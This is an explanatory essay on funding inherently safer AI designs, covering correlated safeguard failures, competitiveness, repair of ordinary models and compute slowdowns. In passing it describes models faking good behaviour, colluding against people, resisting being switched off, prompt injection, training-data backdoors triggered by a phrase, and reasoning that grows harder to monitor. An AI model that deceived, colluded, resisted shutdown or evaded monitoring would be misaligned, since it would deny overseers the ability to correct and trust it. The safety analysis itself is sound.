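The usual economic argument is that companies bear only part of the cost of an accident. Suppose a safer design would cost a company $100 million in lost sales and remove a 1 percent chance of an accident that causes $50 billion in damage. If the company could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, the design would save it an average of only $50 million, so the company has no financial reason to adopt it. But society would avoid an average of $500 million in damage, five times what the design costs the company.

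Research has a similar problem because its results are easy to copy. If LawZero publishes a good way of labelling training data, its competitors can use it without paying for the failed attempts that came before it. *Science of Safe AI* argues that the AI industry gives safety a lower priority because its value is hard to turn into revenue, which makes safety particularly worth funding publicly.

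Companies pay for the kinds of safety their customers notice. Dung and Mai point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback also makes a model more helpful and less likely to insult people, so companies would use it even if they did not worry about catastrophes. An aircraft manufacturer would likewise pay for a controller it could certify. The case for public money is therefore strongest for protection against rare disasters, which customers seldom see and whose damage no single company could pay for.

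### Getting the protection first

Differential technology development, an idea associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means trying to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. It does not require preventing the dangerous ones forever.

Suppose AI that can break into most software arrives in 2028, and proofs that would stop such attacks come into wide use in 2032. People are then exposed for four years. If extra funding brings the proofs forward to 2029, people are exposed for one year, even though the dangerous AI still arrives in 2028.

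ARIA's work on verified software fits this idea well, because a proof that closes a security hole is much more useful to defenders than to attackers. The argument is less clear for designs that would make AI more capable in general. AXIOM, for example, learned some games from very little data. Extending that ability to the real world might produce a robot whose workings are easier to read, but it would also make robots cheaper to build for any purpose.

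Opponents worry that funding safer designs might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. AMI Labs plans to release much of its code openly, and a good world model would improve anyone's planner, including one without guardrails. People could also misuse Scientist AI's honest predictions.

Even proof tools can help frontier companies improve their models. In ARIA's interview about the programme's change of course, Dalrymple said these companies were looking for hard new tasks to train their models on. He said ARIA would release its tools openly so the companies could use them to improve formal reasoning. He called this a win for both sides, since models that are better at proofs would make the tools more valuable.

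He may be right, but a model that reasons better can use that skill for other purposes. Funders would have to ask how much a project speeds up safety work and how much it speeds up general capabilities. A tool that finds gaps in specifications seems a safer choice than a general method for training stronger agents, even if both come from researchers who care about safety.

### Safeguards that fail together

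Dung and Mai argue for using a variety of safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the chance of disaster is still 10 percent, the same as with one safeguard.

Real safeguards probably share some weaknesses but not all, so a less reliable safeguard can be the better addition if it fails for different reasons. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, mostly because of a shared weakness that defeats both in 8 percent of cases. The chance that both fail is then slightly above 8 percent. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness leaves the chance that all fail at about 8 percent. Adding one that fails 20 percent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, lowers it to about 1.6 percent.

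To see which methods share weaknesses, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions in which a method might fail. In this selection, "yes" means that the condition is a problem for the method:

| Condition | Human feedback | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay its cost | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in jumps | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
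| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI systems cooperate against people | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Narrow bad training makes a model misbehave broadly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lessons from safety training carry over badly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person chooses the winner. Representation engineering looks for patterns of activity inside a finished network that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Two other cheap methods, feedback from AI and supervision of strong models by weaker ones, have nearly the same weaknesses as human feedback. Like human feedback, both adjust a model after ordinary pretraining.

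Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these cheap methods alone is highly risky. They recommend public money for Scientist AI in particular, because a publicly funded project would not lose its business if it fell behind competitors.

The comparison is based on judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Their text and table are also inconsistent. The text lists extreme capability as a problem for Scientist AI, but the table marks it "unclear". The text also mentions deception and collusion as dangers of iterated amplification, a costly method in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, but the table rates it as free of both. If the text is right, Scientist AI has two definite weaknesses, as many as representation engineering, which works on ordinary models at little cost.

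The same paper therefore supports both sides. Debate combined with representation engineering would cover every condition except the last, and Dung and Mai want frontier companies to find out whether the two work together. Scientist AI is the only one of the seven methods that they judge to be free of the last condition. It would be an unusually valuable extra safeguard if it worked, but its rating in the table is based on what its designers intend. A trained Predictor might also generalise badly, for instance because of the shared blind spots that are a problem for its safety proof.

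Cost also differs from the other six conditions. A flaw in one safeguard may not matter if another catches the problem, but developers who decline to use Scientist AI because it is too weak or expensive do not have that safeguard at all.

### Why a safer design might not be used

Most opponents find the competitiveness objection decisive. Companies and governments buy AI for what it can do. If one company adopted a safer but much weaker system, its customers could go to a competitor, and the total risk would hardly change. OpenAI's researchers themselves doubt that weight-sparse models will ever reach frontier capabilities. Sutton's bitter lesson is another reason for opponents to expect designs with more built-in structure to fall behind.

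Supporters reply that a safer system can be useful without replacing stronger ones. It could act as a guardrail for them, as LawZero intends, though it would have to keep up with the agent it monitors.

The reply works better in fields with strict safety rules. A hospital or an airline may be unable to use a highly capable model that nobody can certify. A weaker system with good guarantees would then compete with older software or with people, so it has a much better chance. Success in those fields would save lives and might pay for further research, though it would not protect anyone from a frontier model used elsewhere.

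Governments could also make every developer bear the cost by holding all of them to the same safety standard. No company would then lose customers by meeting it. Dung and Mai think political action is central for this reason. The standard would have to apply to foreign developers too. Legislators could hardly require a design that nobody has shown to work, so public money for demonstrations might have to come first.

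Opponents also doubt that the alternatives will be ready in time. ARIA's tools are due in the second half of 2027, New Lines' programme would run for five years, and LawZero still has to expand its team and build its computing centre. Safety research on today's models, by contrast, can reduce risk as soon as a company releases its next version.

Dung and Mai answer that some methods are worth keeping in reserve. If ordinary training began to produce models that resist being switched off, developers would benefit greatly from having another training method ready. That is a reason to fund an alternative even if it will probably never be needed. It justifies spending enough to find out whether the method works at a useful scale, which may cost far less than building a rival to every frontier model.

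### Can ordinary models be repaired?

The need for a reserve depends on how well developers can repair the models they have. The evidence up to late 2025 was mixed. One test is how well models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that the failure rates developers reported had fallen slightly for newer models, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. In one public contest, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks.

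Training can create new faults as well as remove old ones. The same review describes models that were trained to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. It also reports that 250 harmful documents in the training data could be enough to make a model misbehave whenever its input contained a particular phrase.

The case for repairing existing models became stronger in August 2026, when Anthropic reported that its automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research themselves, had mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. If AI can do such work cheaply, developers might fix problems faster than people find them. They could also keep the abilities of those models, which inherently safer designs have had trouble matching.

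Ten successes out of ten is a small sample. Even if the ten failures had been chosen at random from everything that can go wrong, a true success rate as low as 74 percent would produce ten successes in a row about one time in 20. They could not have been chosen at random, because people can only target failures that someone has noticed. A mitigated failure may also return in a new setting or under a determined attack.

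Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, often with the help of other models, for signs of deception or forbidden plans. In September OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor, which makes failures harder to notice. Investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face had relied partly on this kind of record to work out what the agents were trying to do.

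Anthropic's result is good news about repairing faults, but better repair methods would not make up for OpenAI's bad news about detecting them. Suppose a model has 20 serious faults and developers can repair every fault they detect. If they detect 80 percent, four remain. If their detection rate falls to 50 percent, ten remain.

Developers can also detect faults through tests, attacks by their own staff and post-hoc interpretability, so they may be able to repair ordinary models even if the models' written reasoning becomes less useful. OpenAI's finding does make a readable design more valuable, because people could check it for unwanted goals without relying on what the model writes. But the finding doesn't show that any alternative works, and no current design allows such checks on a highly capable system.

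### The award that ARIA cancelled

Opponents of moving research money can take ARIA's cancelled £18 million award for machine learning as a warning that a safety project will probably waste its money if it builds its own version of what large companies are about to sell. Dalrymple moved the programme toward software partly because results come faster there, and he thought AI might change society sooner than he had expected.

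But ARIA did not conclude that patching ordinary models was enough. It kept funding proof tools, which become more useful as commercial models improve. Supporters can argue from this that research money should go to things companies are unlikely to produce by themselves. Examples include good specifications, small proof checkers, LawZero's labelled data and fair comparisons between a safer design and an ordinary model trained with the same computing power.

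This rule suits some proposals better than others. Verified software benefits from every improvement in frontier models. Scientist AI benefits less, because LawZero would train its Predictor from scratch. Commercial AI might help to write the code and label the text, but it could not supply the trained network. LawZero would have to pay for a large training run that ARIA's programme can avoid. It therefore makes sense for LawZero's funders to release the money in stages, depending on whether smaller Predictors succeed.

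### If frontier development slowed down

Slower AI progress would partly answer the objection that safer alternatives will arrive too late, but how much it helped would depend on what governments or companies limited. Suppose a safer design needs ten times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. If the computing power available to every developer quadruples each year, the safer design is about 20 months behind. If it only doubles each year, the safer design is about 40 months behind. The slowdown gives the safer design's developers more time before any given danger arrives, but they still do not catch up with ordinary models.

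Safer designs could catch up if companies agreed not to build ordinary models above a certain level of ability. If computing kept quadrupling each year, a safer design would reach that level 20 months after ordinary models did, or sooner if researchers made it more efficient. The competitiveness objection would then be much weaker, because customers could no longer switch to a stronger model. This would work only if the major developers, including those in other countries, kept to the agreement.

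A limit on the computing used for training would have the opposite effect, because it would stop the design that needs ten times as much computing long before the ordinary one. Governments would have to exempt research on safer designs or give it a higher limit, and somebody would have to decide which designs qualified. In September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a world body to supervise AI independently of the companies, according to TVN24. Such a body could decide this, but it would need comparative safety tests that researchers have not yet run.

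A slowdown would also give developers more time to repair ordinary models. The reserve might matter less if the automated methods that Anthropic tested kept improving. But if models' reasoning kept getting harder to monitor, the extra time would do little to fix faults that nobody could see, and funding readable designs would become more urgent.
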